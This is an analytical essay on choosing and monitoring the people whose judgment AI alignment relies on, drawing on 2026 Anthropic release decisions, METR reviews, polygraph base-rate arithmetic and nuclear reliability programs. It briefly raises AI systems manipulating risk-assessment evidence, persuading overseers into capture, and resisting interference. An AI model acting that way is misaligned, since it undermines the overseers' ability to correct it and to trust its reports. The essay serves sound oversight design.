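# Selecting and preparing the people whose judgment an AI alignment scheme relies on

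## Where alignment schemes depend on particular people

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, even when the systems can do things that their supervisors cannot check for themselves. Most writing on the subject concerns algorithms and training methods, but nearly all of those methods depend at some point on a particular person judging something correctly. That person might compare two answers, approve a new model, or notice that a running system has gone wrong and switch it off. A *designated overseer* is a named person whose verdict an AI system's training, release, correction or shutdown formally depends on.

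For decades, other fields have had to work out how to choose people whose judgment they rely on, train them and keep them fit for the work. Armed forces vet the people who handle nuclear weapons, space agencies select astronauts, and regulators license nuclear reactor operators. Alignment researchers have paid less attention to this problem. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argue in *AI alignment is a human problem*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, that human judgments enter every stage of alignment training, from curating the data to auditing the AI, yet their cognitive and social properties "remain strikingly under-examined". Anyone who writes a *readiness criterion* for AI overseers (a stated condition that a person must meet before taking or keeping the post) will therefore have to borrow much of the evidence from other fields.

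### One approval, and what it asks of the approver

In February 2026, Anthropic had to determine whether its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had crossed a threshold for AI research ability, set roughly at fully automating entry-level research work. Anthropic (2026) determined that it had not, but added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments that were more subjective than the company would like. A Risk Report from the same month argued more broadly that the risk of a catastrophe from this model automating research in any field was very low.

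METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, reviewed that case with access to some non-public material and found the evidence inadequate. Part of the evidence came from an internal survey on how people used the model. METR objected to the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. The summary of the results also counted one missing response as a "no". The argument was incomplete too, since AI could speed up AI research a great deal before automating it fully. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of evidence that arrived after the model's release, including METR's own tests.

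METR reviewed the written case, not the release decision, but the episode gives a fair idea of the difficulties an approver faces. The approver has to notice where a blank was treated as a "no" and where the argument skips a step. They also have to make the awkward decision of what to do when a conclusion is probably true but the case for it is weak. Waiting for better evidence costs the company money and may let competitors get ahead, and the approver may well own part of the company.

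The same problem arose again in August 2026, with a thinner margin. By then Anthropic's threshold for automated research was a doubling of the rate of progress in AI capabilities. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, though not yet by a factor of 2. In the private version of the report, the central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low and thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. More data might not have settled the matter. According to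 METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine it.

Judgments like this are likely to get harder, because AI systems now do a good part of the research in question. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic used ratings from its own models to estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes an exchange in which a critic, Nathan Calvin, criticized the company over the 26% and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that it was ordinary business. The February version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) warns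 that AI systems might come to do much of the analysis behind risk assessments, and that analysts should then treat key evidence as open to manipulation by those systems. An approver would then be judging a model partly on work that the model, or a closely related one, had helped to produce.

### Four roles

The largest group of overseers is the people whose judgments an AI learns from. In a common method, a labeller reads two answers to the same request and marks the better one. Developers train a separate model to predict those marks, then train the AI to produce answers that this model scores highly. If labellers overrate confident prose, the AI learns to write that way.

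Two other proposals are for questions too hard for a labeller to judge directly. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides and a human judge picks the winner. The hope, which researchers have since tested in experiments, is that following an argument is easier than answering the question unaided. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard question into smaller ones, gives those to copies of the current AI and combines the replies into an answer. Developers train the next AI to give that answer directly, then repeat the cycle with the stronger AI. If the person splits questions badly, the resulting errors can carry into every later round.

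Voudouris and colleagues list five bottlenecks in human supervision: biased and context-sensitive judgment, plural and contested values, limited attention and throughput, limited counterfactual reasoning, and verification that only experts can do. Choosing and training people could plausibly ease several of these. A physicist can check a physics answer that a layperson cannot, and some people concentrate for longer than others. Selection and training do much less to resolve contested values. No test will find a person whose values are right for everybody, so the problem is whom the judges represent, which is more political than psychological.

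Release decisions involve far fewer people and verdicts. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to make its model Claude Mythos Preview generally available, citing a large increase in capabilities, and gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. In a later, less clear-cut case, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 could help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. The company held this judgment "with some uncertainty" and deployed a companion model, Claude Fable 5.1, with biological safeguards.

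Authority to stop a system sometimes means withholding a signature in a meeting. It can also mean cutting off an AI agent in the middle of a task, at night, on a few minutes' evidence. Suppose an engineer on call sees an agent start deleting files. This could be a fault, or it could be an unusual but correct step in the job. The engineer needs to know the system's normal behavior well enough to tell, and must be willing to look foolish over a false alarm. (The European Union's AI Act includes a competence requirement for some people in this sort of position.)

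The heaviest demands fall on the *principal*, the person or group whose instructions and corrections an AI accepts by design. In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) propose building AI whose overriding objective is to empower designated human principals to guide, correct and control it. ("Corrigible" means open to correction.) They propose this because nobody knows how to write down human values completely, and because a capable AI with almost any goal has some reason to gain power and resist interference. An AI built this way would partly avoid these problems. But it would add little wisdom of its own, so the outcome would depend very heavily on who the principals were.

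### Harms on how to pick a principal

In an online discussion, Max Harms, who co-wrote that proposal, addressed a skeptical reader's objection that finding a wise, benevolent and stable person looks a lot like the problem of building a wise, benevolent and stable AI. Nobody can say exactly what wisdom is, a candidate may behave differently in power than under examination, and pressure or flattery may exploit a weakness that no test revealed.

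Harms claimed no special trick. The plan was to start from people who had already earned trust, ask them how they would go about the search, and look for names that came up independently. Harms would get to know people with a wide reputation for trustworthiness and find out what the reputation rested on. Among the candidates, Harms would favor:

- older people who had been under intense pressure and thrived without changing deeply
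- people who could cooperate, and who changed their minds when shown a good argument
- people with little vested interest, whose concern was for legacy, principles and the good of the many

Harms also wanted as much diversity as the quality bar allowed, because Harms thought agreement among different people is sturdier than groupthink. Harms expected to have a good chance of succeeding, given a year, plenty of money and access, and freedom from outside pressure.

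Harms doubted that the method would work reliably against people who were trying to manipulate, deceive or pressure the selector. Those are roughly the conditions to expect, because a post with authority over a very powerful AI would attract people who want that authority, and they could read the criteria too. Independent recommendations help only while they stay independent, and an ambitious candidate can cultivate several recommenders. Harms liked the idea of governments choosing five wise people as stewards, but did not trust governments to choose well. Harms held that if acceptably wise principals cannot be found, the remaining option is to stop work on more capable AI altogether.

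Harms offered the criteria as personal judgment, without data. Each criterion implies a prediction, for instance that people who stayed calm in past crises will stay calm in a new one. Evidence from other professions could support or contradict these predictions.

### Who holds such posts in 2026

Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on the development or deployment plans that follow from it. The officer, an Anthropic employee, also approves relevant development and deployment decisions, reviews major contracts, receives reports of noncompliance and decides how to interpret the policy. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, took over the post in 2024 from Sam McCandlish, another co-founder.

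The policy's governance section lists the officer's duties but sets no qualifications for the role and no procedure for appointing someone to it. The requirements for outside reviewers are much stricter, even though reviewers only comment on a Risk Report and have no vote on it. They need incentives to be candid and significant expertise in evaluating dangerous capabilities, including how such evaluations can mislead. Neither reviewers nor anyone above them in their organization's reporting line may have a financial interest in Anthropic, or a family member, romantic partner or housemate there.

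The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders whose job is to hold the company to its mission, have authority over the pair. Both must explicitly approve a Risk Report when the case for going ahead relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that rivals' systems pose much of the danger anyway. The Trust can also demand an outside review, and it approves the choice of reviewers and appoints its own new members. Anthropic (2026) announced in July that the Trust had added Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and said the trustees are chosen for expertise across many areas and hold no equity in the company. When Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors, joined the board in February, Anthropic cited his record of good judgment when stakes were high.

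It is unclear how much the Trust could do in a real conflict. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's stock-market filing as leaving the founders largely in charge and able to overrule the Trust if employees side with them. Mowshowitz also thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not like an AI safety body. Careers like Bernanke's or Liddell's are evidence of composure and experience in finance and government. Whether these would help them interpret a disputed capability evaluation is a fairly hard empirical question. Other developers may also divide the duties differently than Anthropic does.

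### Three ways an overseer can fail

An overseer who is honest and healthy can still have *poor judgment* and misread the evidence. For example, they might approve a conclusion based on a small, badly framed survey.

*Impairment* is different because the person used to be good at the job. Exhaustion, illness, drink, grief or cognitive decline can take away an ability the person had when tested. Harms prefers older candidates, and a long life does give more evidence of character, but age also raises the risk of decline.

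*Betrayal or capture* covers overseers whose judgment is sound but serves someone else's ends. Betrayal is deliberate, as when an insider abuses access or takes a bribe. Capture can happen gradually to an honest person through friendships, stock options or years of hearing one side, and a persuasive AI could also cause it. To guard against this possibility, Anthropic recommended in February 2026 that the most capable systems have controls on insiders "up to and including the company's CEO".

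Poor judgment, impairment and betrayal are worth distinguishing mainly because their remedies differ. Tests and training before appointment can help with poor judgment, but they do little about impairment that sets in years later, which colleagues or doctors have to notice when it happens. Someone planning a betrayal will try to pass every test and look normal afterwards, so protection has to come largely from limits on what one person can do alone.

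### Why experience teaches so little here

People get better at judging when they make many similar decisions and soon find out which were right. Labellers can learn this way because a supervisor can include items with known answers, but approvers mostly cannot. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, so an officer who approves each one would need five to ten years to approve twenty. The outcomes also provide little evidence of whether the officer decided correctly. If nothing terrible follows an approval, the model may have been safe or the company may have been lucky, and if the officer refuses, nobody sees what the model would have done.

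Suppose an officer approves twenty models that should have failed, and each has a 1% chance of causing a disaster. The chance that none of them does is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. With that clean record, the officer would look experienced and successful, and would probably feel that way too. Only a disaster could correct that impression, and it might be irreversible.

Outside review can partly substitute for feedback from events, because reviewers can assess the reasoning before anything goes wrong. METR judged that the report on Opus 4.6 reached the right conclusion on inadequate evidence. Events alone would never have exposed that flaw, because the conclusion was right. METR's review came in May, though, and the report was dated February.

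The same shortage of outcomes makes it hard to test candidates for the job. In the psychology of selection, the *criterion* is the later outcome that a test should predict, such as a supervisor's rating after two years of work. *Validity* is how well the test measures or predicts what its users want it to. For prediction, researchers express validity as a correlation, written r, between people's scores at selection and the later criterion. At 0 the scores have no linear relationship to the outcome, and at 1 they predict it perfectly. Researchers can collect the criterion for labellers in a week, but for release officers they have hardly anything to correlate the scores with, since sound approvals and lucky ones look the same.

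The *base rate* also matters. This is the share of a population that has the trait, or will show the behavior, that a screen looks for. Careless labelling might have a base rate of one in five. Betrayal by senior people with clean records is presumably very rare, though nobody knows the rate.

Selectors can *select out*, rejecting people for disqualifying traits such as a financial stake in the verdict, or *select in*, choosing people for traits linked to good performance. Harms's list mostly selects in, apart from the condition about vested interests, and Anthropic's rules for outside reviewers do some of each. Selecting in works fairly well against poor judgment, because everyone has judgment to some degree and a test only has to find the people with more of it. Guarding against betrayal calls for selecting out, which means searching many sound candidates for a rare trait that the few who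 have it have strong reasons to hide.

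## What theory says about screening for rare failures

A search of that kind can fail for arithmetic reasons, even with a fairly good test. A test's *hit rate* is the share of unfit people whom it flags, and its *false-alarm rate* is the share of fit people whom it flags. A selector wants to know how likely a flagged candidate is to be unfit, which depends on both rates and on the base rate.

Suppose N people take the test, with base rate p, hit rate h and false-alarm rate f. N × p of them are unfit, and the test flags N × p × h of those. The other N × (1 − p) are fit, and the test flags N × (1 − p) × f of those. N cancels out, so the share of flagged people who are truly unfit is:

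p × h ÷ (p × h + (1 − p) × f)

By Bayes' theorem, the odds that a flagged person is unfit equal p/(1 − p) times h/f. The quality of the test affects only h/f. If one person in a thousand is unfit, p/(1 − p) is 1/999, so h/f has to reach 999 before a flag is as likely to be right as wrong.

*Base Rates and Bayes' Theorem*, a set of lecture slides (Vrieze, 2016), compares the results of one medical test in two clinics. The test detects 87.5% of cases and wrongly flags 10% of healthy patients. About 8% of positive results are correct in the clinic where 1% of patients have the disease, compared with about 74% in the clinic where 25% have it. *Visualizing the Bayesian 2-test case*, a paper on medical decisions, cites a study by Eddy in which physicians often failed to combine such figures correctly for a breast cancer screen. A hiring committee would presumably be no better at combining them.

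A *false positive* is a fit person whom a screen flags. A footnote in the National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) defines the term the opposite way, as a deceptive person whom the test identifies as truthful. The passage it explains, which comes from an earlier report on the polygraph, uses the term in its ordinary sense.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

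A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily responses during questioning, and an examiner infers from the record whether the person is lying. The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) contains the standard worked example of screening for a rare threat. In the example, 10 of 10,000 government employees are spies, and the test has an accuracy index of 0.90, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is generous, since the Council reported a median of 0.86 across 52 sets of laboratory data and thought that accuracy in real screening was almost certainly lower.

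An agency can set the threshold for failing the test wherever it likes. The table gives the expected results for two thresholds and for clearing everyone without testing.

| Policy | People flagged | Spies caught | Spies missed | Loyal employees flagged | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive setting | 1,606 | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 1,600 |
| Strict setting | 41 | 2 | 8 | 39 | 47 |
| Clear everyone | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

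The sensitive setting flags 1,606 people, of whom only 8, or about one in 200, are spies, and investigators have no better test for finding them. The strict setting clears nearly all the loyal employees, but it also clears 8 of the 10 spies. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so reducing both requires a more accurate test.

Even accuracy matters less than the base rate. The National Research Council calculated that the number of false positives for each liar caught is about 1,000 times higher when 1 person in 1,000 is a serious risk than when 1 in 2 is. This follows from the formula above, because (1 − p)/p is 999 in the first population and 1 in the second. With 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty, between 83% and 98% of those who fail the same hypothetical test would be guilty. So a polygraph result that a detective has good reason to trust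 can be nearly worthless for screening staff.

In practice, agencies seem to have chosen lenient thresholds. The Department of Defense reported that 290 of 8,784 counterintelligence examinations, about 3%, produced significant responses or substantive information. The National Research Council inferred that most major threats who took such a test would pass. For example, it said that three such tests over 15 years would probably not have exposed Robert Hanssen, who spied from inside the FBI, before he did considerable damage. Harsher screening caused problems too. At one point the CIA had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases, and the officers were in effect suspended, some for years.

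Testing fewer people is a partial remedy. The Department of Energy cut its polygraph program from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500 in 2006–2007, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. A cut like this reduces the number of false positives, but a particular flag is no more likely to be right unless the smaller group has a higher base rate of spies, which it might if spies seek out the most sensitive posts.

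### Two hundred candidates, one of them unfit

Now suppose that 200 people are candidates for posts as AI overseers and one of them would betray the trust. The screen has an 80% hit rate and a 16% false-alarm rate, the same as the polygraph's sensitive setting. It has an 80% chance of flagging the unfit candidate, and on average it also flags about 32 of the 199 fit ones. That is an average of 0.8 correct flags out of about 33, or roughly 1 in 40.

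A flag is therefore almost no proof that a candidate is unfit. A pass is more useful, because it lowers the chance that a candidate is unfit from 1 in 200 to about 1 in 840. A developer that needs five overseers still has about 167 people to choose from and may not much mind having turned away 32 good ones. Screening existing staff is different, because each false positive can end a career and lose the developer an experienced employee.

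The comparison assumes a large pool of candidates, though. At Anthropic, the post of Responsible Scaling Officer went from one co-founder to another, and the number of people who understand both the technology and the company well enough may be closer to 6 than to 200. In a pool that small, wrongly rejecting one fit candidate in six is a serious loss.

The 80% hit rate is also optimistic. Polygraph researchers mostly tested whether people were lying about a specific recent event, such as a mock crime. Someone selecting overseers wants to predict an act that the candidate may not have thought of yet. The National Research Council found no explicit statement of a plausible theory linking evidence of one kind of past behavior, such as drug use, to a different kind of future behavior, such as revealing secrets. It also worried that people who pose major threats might learn to beat the test, since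 they have the most reason to try. If coaching cut the hit rate for unfit candidates to 40%, the chance that someone who passed was unfit would be about 1 in 280. At 16%, the screen would flag fit and unfit people equally often, so a pass would carry no information.

A second test would help if its errors were independent of the first's. In Vrieze's example, the second test has a 70% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate. About 1 in 4 of the overseer candidates flagged by both tests would be unfit, up from 1 in 40, but both tests would flag an unfit candidate only 56% of the time. Valid tests with independent errors are rare, however. Two questionnaires that measure willingness to admit faults will tend to flag the same candid people and pass the same practiced liars.

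### When a test does worse than no test

In the polygraph example, the strict setting classifies over 99.5% of employees correctly, which sounds excellent. Clearing everyone without a test classifies 99.9% correctly.

Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, made this comparison the standard for judging a test. To be efficient, a test must produce more correct decisions than predicting from the base rate alone, which for a rare trait means always predicting that the person lacks it. Always predicting "fit" is wrong for a share p of people. Using the test removes p × h of those errors and adds (1 − p) × f new ones. The test therefore does better only if p × h is larger than (1 − p) × f, which means that more than half of its flags must be right. For the overseer screen, that requires a base rate above 1 in 6.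 At a base rate of 1 in 200, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 16% to about 0.4%.

A test can fall short of this standard without missing anyone. Vrieze gives figures for a scale from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a widely used clinical questionnaire. With a base rate of 16% and the lower of two cutoffs, the scale identified every true case but classified only 74% of people correctly, while predicting "no" for everyone would have been right 84% of the time. With a base rate of 45%, the scale did much better than predicting "no" for everyone.

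Meehl and Rosen complained that test developers almost never reported base rates, which made most clinical tests difficult or impossible to evaluate in this way. Anyone designing a screen for overseers also lacks base rates.

Their standard counts all errors equally, but missing a spy is usually worse than flagging a loyal employee, so an agency could rationally prefer 1,600 errors to 10. In the overseer case, about 40 fit people are flagged for every unfit one, so it makes sense to reject a flagged candidate if appointing an unfit overseer would do more than roughly 40 times the harm of turning away a fit one. That condition seems easy to meet when the overseer can approve a model that might cause a catastrophe. It is harder to meet for someone already in the post, because removing them also deprives the developer of their experience and may leave the job vacant during a crisis. The case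 for a low threshold for suspicion is therefore stronger at appointment than afterwards.

If unfit candidates pass a screening test as often as everyone else, rejecting the people it flags only shrinks the pool, no matter how harmful a failure would be.

### Deterrence and disclosure

Defenders of polygraph screening reply that some of its benefits hardly depend on accuracy. People who expect a test may decide not to apply, or not to misbehave, and people taking one may admit things they would otherwise hide. In 2002 a commission led by William Webster, a former FBI director, recommended more polygraph screening at the FBI without taking a position on whether the polygraph can detect lies. The National Research Council considered such benefits likely, though it found strikingly little scientific evidence on what produces deterrence.

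If the benefits are real, they come from what people believe about the test. The National Research Council found no evidence that a polygraph draws out confessions more readily than an inert machine the person believes is a polygraph. It expected that evidence of a technique's inaccuracy would eventually make the technique less useful. This is a particular problem for AI developers, whose senior staff can read the research and work out that the machine is a bluff.

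The belief can also do harm when the people running the program hold it. Officials in several agencies made comments to the National Research Council suggesting a widespread view that anyone who passes has been "cleared". With a lenient threshold, a pass adds little to what the agency already knew, which is that very few employees are spies. An employer who relies on a pass might drop other precautions. The National Research Council cites a warning from industrial psychologists about a firm that introduces an honesty test for applicants, removes its video surveillance and ends up with more theft.

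Disclosure is the better reason to screen, at least for overseers. A developer that asks candidates about shareholdings, outside employers and close relationships will get many honest answers, and it can check some of them against records. A false answer also gives the developer clear grounds for dismissal later. These benefits don't require a lie detector, or much confidence that the screen finds the worst people. Deterrence by an inaccurate test seems a much weaker justification, and it disappears if the developer then relaxes its checks on people who pass.

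### Whether an experienced judge can do better

Max Harms's plan for finding principals relied more on personal knowledge of the candidates than on tests. Whether that would work better depends on when trained intuition can be trusted. Kahneman and Klein took up this question in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Klein had long studied the successes of experts such as firefighting commanders, and Kahneman had long documented errors of judgment, so they expected to disagree, but they mostly agreed.

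Both accepted an account of intuition as recognition, in which something about a situation calls up a stored pattern that supplies the answer. This works only if the environment is regular enough that observable cues are reliably connected to outcomes, and the person has had long practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, although at first they could not explain how. Traders picking stocks don't meet the first condition, because the price already reflects any useful public information.

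Kahneman and Klein cite a review by Shanteau, which found that experienced livestock judges, astronomers and test pilots performed well, but experienced clinical psychologists, intelligence analysts and personnel selectors did not. The finding about selectors is a reason to doubt that interviews can identify good overseers. Kahneman himself once assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, and felt strongly that he knew how each one would do in combat. He kept that feeling even after reports from the training school showed that the assessments had negligible validity.

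Harms's plan avoids part of this problem, since people who have known a candidate for twenty years have seen far more of the candidate than an interviewer has. But they have rarely seen the candidate hold great and unaccountable power. Selectors also see how the people they appointed turned out but never learn whether the ones they rejected would have done better.

The overseer's own decisions meet the two conditions to very different degrees:

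- Labelling can meet both.
- An engineer who stops misbehaving agents may see the same faults recur and soon learn whether each stop was right. A completely new kind of failure is different, and Kahneman and Klein give the comparable case of firefighters in a skyscraper whose structural heat shielding has unexpected damage.
- Approving a release fails on feedback and probably on regularity as well, because a sign of safety in one model may mean little in a more capable one.

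The problem is worse when mistakes are irreversible. Feedback comes too late to correct the decision, and there may be no later decision to apply it to.

An approver may not notice where their competence ends. Shanteau listed auditors among both the experts who perform well and those who perform poorly. They seemed to do well with hard data such as accounts receivable and much less well with signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and regard it as the rule. A release officer might get prompt feedback on forecasts of a model's test scores, become good at them, and carry that confidence into a judgment about catastrophe, on which they have had no feedback. Confidence is a poor guide to competence because it often depends on how consistent the evidence is rather than how good it is. For example, five indicators will be very consistent if they all rest on the same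 employees' impressions.

Formulas outperform human judges in some fields where outcomes are hard to predict. In a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, formulas predicted better than people in 63, about equally well in 65 and worse in 8. Much of the advantage comes from consistency, since people often judge the same case differently on different days. But a formula needs a reliable criterion and a body of similar cases, and release decisions have neither. A developer could still use a fixed checklist to make its approvers more consistent, though that would not necessarily make them more accurate.

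### What joint approval buys

Requiring several signatures offers some protection even when nobody can tell which signer is unfit. If each overseer independently has a 1 in 200 chance of being a betrayer, the chance that two signers are both betrayers is 1 in 40,000. The screen above reduced the chance for a single overseer only from 1 in 200 to about 1 in 840. The gain from a second signature depends on the signers having no connection, such as a common patron, that would lead both to betray.

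The same multiplication applies to honest mistakes. Suppose each of three people wrongly approves a dangerous model 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three approve it 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

If a shared cause misleads all three signers at once in 5% of cases, and their errors are independent in the rest, the chance that all three wrongly approve is 5% + 95% × 0.1%, or about 5%. That is about fifty times the 0.1% chance when their errors are always independent. Even with ten signers, the chance is still 5%. Halving how often the shared cause occurs would lower it more than adding any number of signers.

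Shared causes of error are easy to find in the release decisions of 2026. Everyone who relied on the summary of Anthropic's staff survey would have read a missing response as a "no". Signers may all own stock in the company or depend on analysis by the same AI. Giving each signer different evidence, or including someone with their own data, addresses the problem more directly than adding a fourth colleague who reads the same report.

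The *premortem*, which Kahneman and Klein both endorse, is an inexpensive technique for addressing one shared cause, people's tendency to stop voicing doubts once their organization has committed to a plan. The team imagines that its plan has ended in disaster. Each person takes two minutes to write down why, and a facilitator then collects reasons from everyone, starting with the leader. This can bring out an objection that somebody already had, but it will not reveal a flaw in the data that nobody in the room has noticed.

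One person should be able to order a shutdown, which is the opposite of the rule for a release. If three people must all agree to stop a system, and each fails to act 10% of the time, the shutdown fails about 27% of the time. If any one of them can stop the system alone, the shutdown fails only when all three fail to act.

Requiring unanimity for releases has a similar drawback. If each of three signers wrongly refuses a safe model 10% of the time, independently, together they block about 27% of safe models. A developer losing that many releases would probably press all three to be more lenient, which would give their errors a shared cause.

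## Records of nuclear and biological reliability programs

US missile crews have worked under rules with a similar asymmetry. According to *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* (Abrams, 1991), once the authorization code for land-based missiles arrived, four officers in two separate launch centers each had to decide to fire, while any other center could send a command to block the launch. The military also requires people with access to the weapons to be certified under a *personnel reliability program*, a scheme that approves people for dangerous duties, watches them continuously and removes those who no longer qualify. The records of these programs are good evidence of how such a scheme works and how many people it removes, but poor evidence of how much harm it prevents.

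### Getting a certificate

The Department of Defense manual *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015) contains the rules for all the armed services. The Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP)* (2024) reprints that manual with Air Force additions.

The program covers two classes of posts. "Critical" posts mostly combine access to a weapon with the technical knowledge to misuse it, as with missile crews, bomber pilots and people who handle launch codes. "Controlled" posts give access without that knowledge, as with crane operators and many guards. Cooks and clerks on the same base need no certificate. Visitors don't need one either if their escort is certified and could recognize tampering. Commanders must keep the number of covered posts to a minimum and review the list every year.

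A *certifying official*, usually the unit's commander, decides whether each candidate is reliable. The decision rests on several checks:

- a background investigation, which is deeper for critical posts
- a medical officer's review of the candidate's health records
- the certifying official's own reading of the personnel file
- an interview in person, separate from any routine welcome briefing
- a drug test, and signs that the candidate can learn the technical work

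If the investigation for a critical post is still under way, the official can grant an interim certificate. Two people with interim certificates may not serve together as a two-person team, so at least one member of each team has been fully vetted.

Candidates should be dependable, alert, flexible, emotionally stable and loyal, with sound judgment and a positive attitude toward nuclear weapons duty. The manual has no scores or cutoffs for these qualities. It lists warning signs, such as unpaid debts or unexplained wealth, and circumstances that might excuse them, but leaves the decision to the certifying official's "overall common sense judgment". A few findings disqualify a person automatically, including drug dealing, a revoked security clearance, and any past use of a drug that can cause flashbacks. Losing the certifying official's confidence is also automatically disqualifying, so the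 list is effectively open-ended.

Kahneman and Klein's work gives little reason to trust a commander's impression from one interview. But the commander then works near the person for months or years, and most of the program's value probably comes from that period.

### Watching, suspending and removing

Certified people must report anything about themselves or their certified colleagues that might affect reliability. In the Air Force, failing to report can count as a sign of unreliability. Medical staff must tell the certifying official immediately about a new prescription that could impair someone's judgment. Military members take a drug test every calendar year, and some people who work with nuclear command codes also face random polygraph examinations. An airman who goes unmonitored for more than 60 days, for instance on deployment, goes through a records check and another interview before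 returning to nuclear duty.

This system depends on people volunteering information that could lead to them or a friend losing a job. The manual includes provisions meant to make the consequences less severe. An official can *suspend* someone, which takes the person off nuclear duties without starting a permanent removal. A suspension lasts up to three months at first, and the official can extend it to a year. If a victim of sexual assault has chosen to report confidentially, a medical officer can advise suspending the victim without telling the commander why.

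*Decertification* is removal from the duties the program covers. The certifying official must give the person written reasons within 15 working days. A *reviewing official*, normally the next commander up, then has 15 working days to examine the case and decide. Under Air Force rules, a suspended person whose problem persists must be out of the program by the end of the year.

Removal goes on a person's permanent record, so people have a reason to hide a drinking problem or depression, even though removal isn't a punishment and the person may be suitable for other work.

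Reinstatement after removal is possible but slow. The reason for removal must no longer apply, the head of the service or agency (or a delegate) must approve, and the person must repeat the initial screening. Someone removed for an alcohol disorder must first complete treatment and a year of aftercare, then get a favorable psychological evaluation.

The chain of certification has to end somewhere. Reviewing officials certify the certifying officials below them, and the Air Force's Vice Chief of Staff certifies those who head its major commands. But Air Force commanders above the level of a wing (roughly, a base's main unit) can certify others without being certified themselves, unless their own post is on the list. An AI developer would face a more acute version of this problem. At Anthropic, only the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust could plausibly certify the chief executive.

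### The Energy Department's version

The Department of Energy, whose laboratories and plants build and maintain the warheads, runs its own Human Reliability Program. It covers work on nuclear explosives, access to the most sensitive quantities of weapons material, and knowledge of weak points in the protection of shipments. Managers who want to add another kind of post must first analyze whether physical or administrative controls could make certification unnecessary, and must use those controls instead if they are practical. AI developers would seem to do well to consider controls first too, since removing a dangerous power from a post is easier than finding a person who will never abuse it.

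Under Department of Energy rules, a certificate lasts 12 months. Each renewal requires a supervisor's review, a medical assessment, an interview with a psychologist, a management evaluation and a check of the person's security file. Everyone takes a written psychological test on entry and again every third year. Staff also take unannounced drug and alcohol tests at least once every 12 months. Anyone who has been on sick leave for five days in a row must see the program's doctor or psychologist before returning.

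The military program relies more on existing health records and brings in a mental health specialist when something in them calls for it. Abrams had recommended that a physician examine every military candidate and that the services use standardized psychological tests, but as of 1991 the services had done neither. Regular testing could help the psychologist spot decline by providing earlier results for comparison, but it is much less clear that a questionnaire every three years would expose a planned theft.

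The Energy Department protects people better against mistaken removal. A supervisor with credible evidence of a problem must take the person off the work at once and explain why in writing within 24 hours. The removal does not in itself affect pay. Someone who then loses certification can ask the site manager to reconsider, or request a hearing with witnesses and a lawyer, after which the Deputy Secretary of Energy makes the final decision.

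The two departments also disagree about who is unfit. A person who took LSD once, ten years ago, and never had a flashback can qualify for the Energy program but not for the military one. The two rules can't both be based on the same measurement of risk, and probably neither is based on any measurement.

Neither program changed much in 2025 or 2026. In July 2026, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, the official list kept by the Department of War (the renamed Defense Department), still showed the 2015 manual, whose latest amendment was an administrative one in May 2022. The Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), a rule published in May, would have made the Energy program's regulation expire after five years unless the department renewed it. Many other regulations the rule covered would have had only one year. According to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based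 Regulating* (2026), the department withdrew the rule on July 9 after adverse comments, but may still pursue the same change through a companion proposal.

### Sixteen years of removals

Abrams, a physician at Stanford, assembled the military program's yearly reports for 1975 to 1990. The table shows some of those years.

| Year | People in the program | Decertified | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 119,625 | 5,128 | 4.3% |
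| 1978 | 116,253 | 5,797 | 5.0% |
| 1983 | 104,772 | 5,085 | 4.9% |
| 1984 | 103,832 | 3,766 | 3.6% |
| 1986 | 97,693 | 2,531 | 2.6% |
| 1990 | 66,510 | 1,900 | 2.9% |

The program shrank because the military had fewer weapons, stored them at fewer sites and replaced some guards with automatic surveillance. It is less clear why the removal rate fell. Commanders might have become more lenient, or entry screening might have improved. Abrams found no evidence of leniency and attributed most of the fall to drug testing and a "zero tolerance" policy, both introduced in 1981. Consistent with this, removals for drugs fell considerably while removals for alcohol rose.

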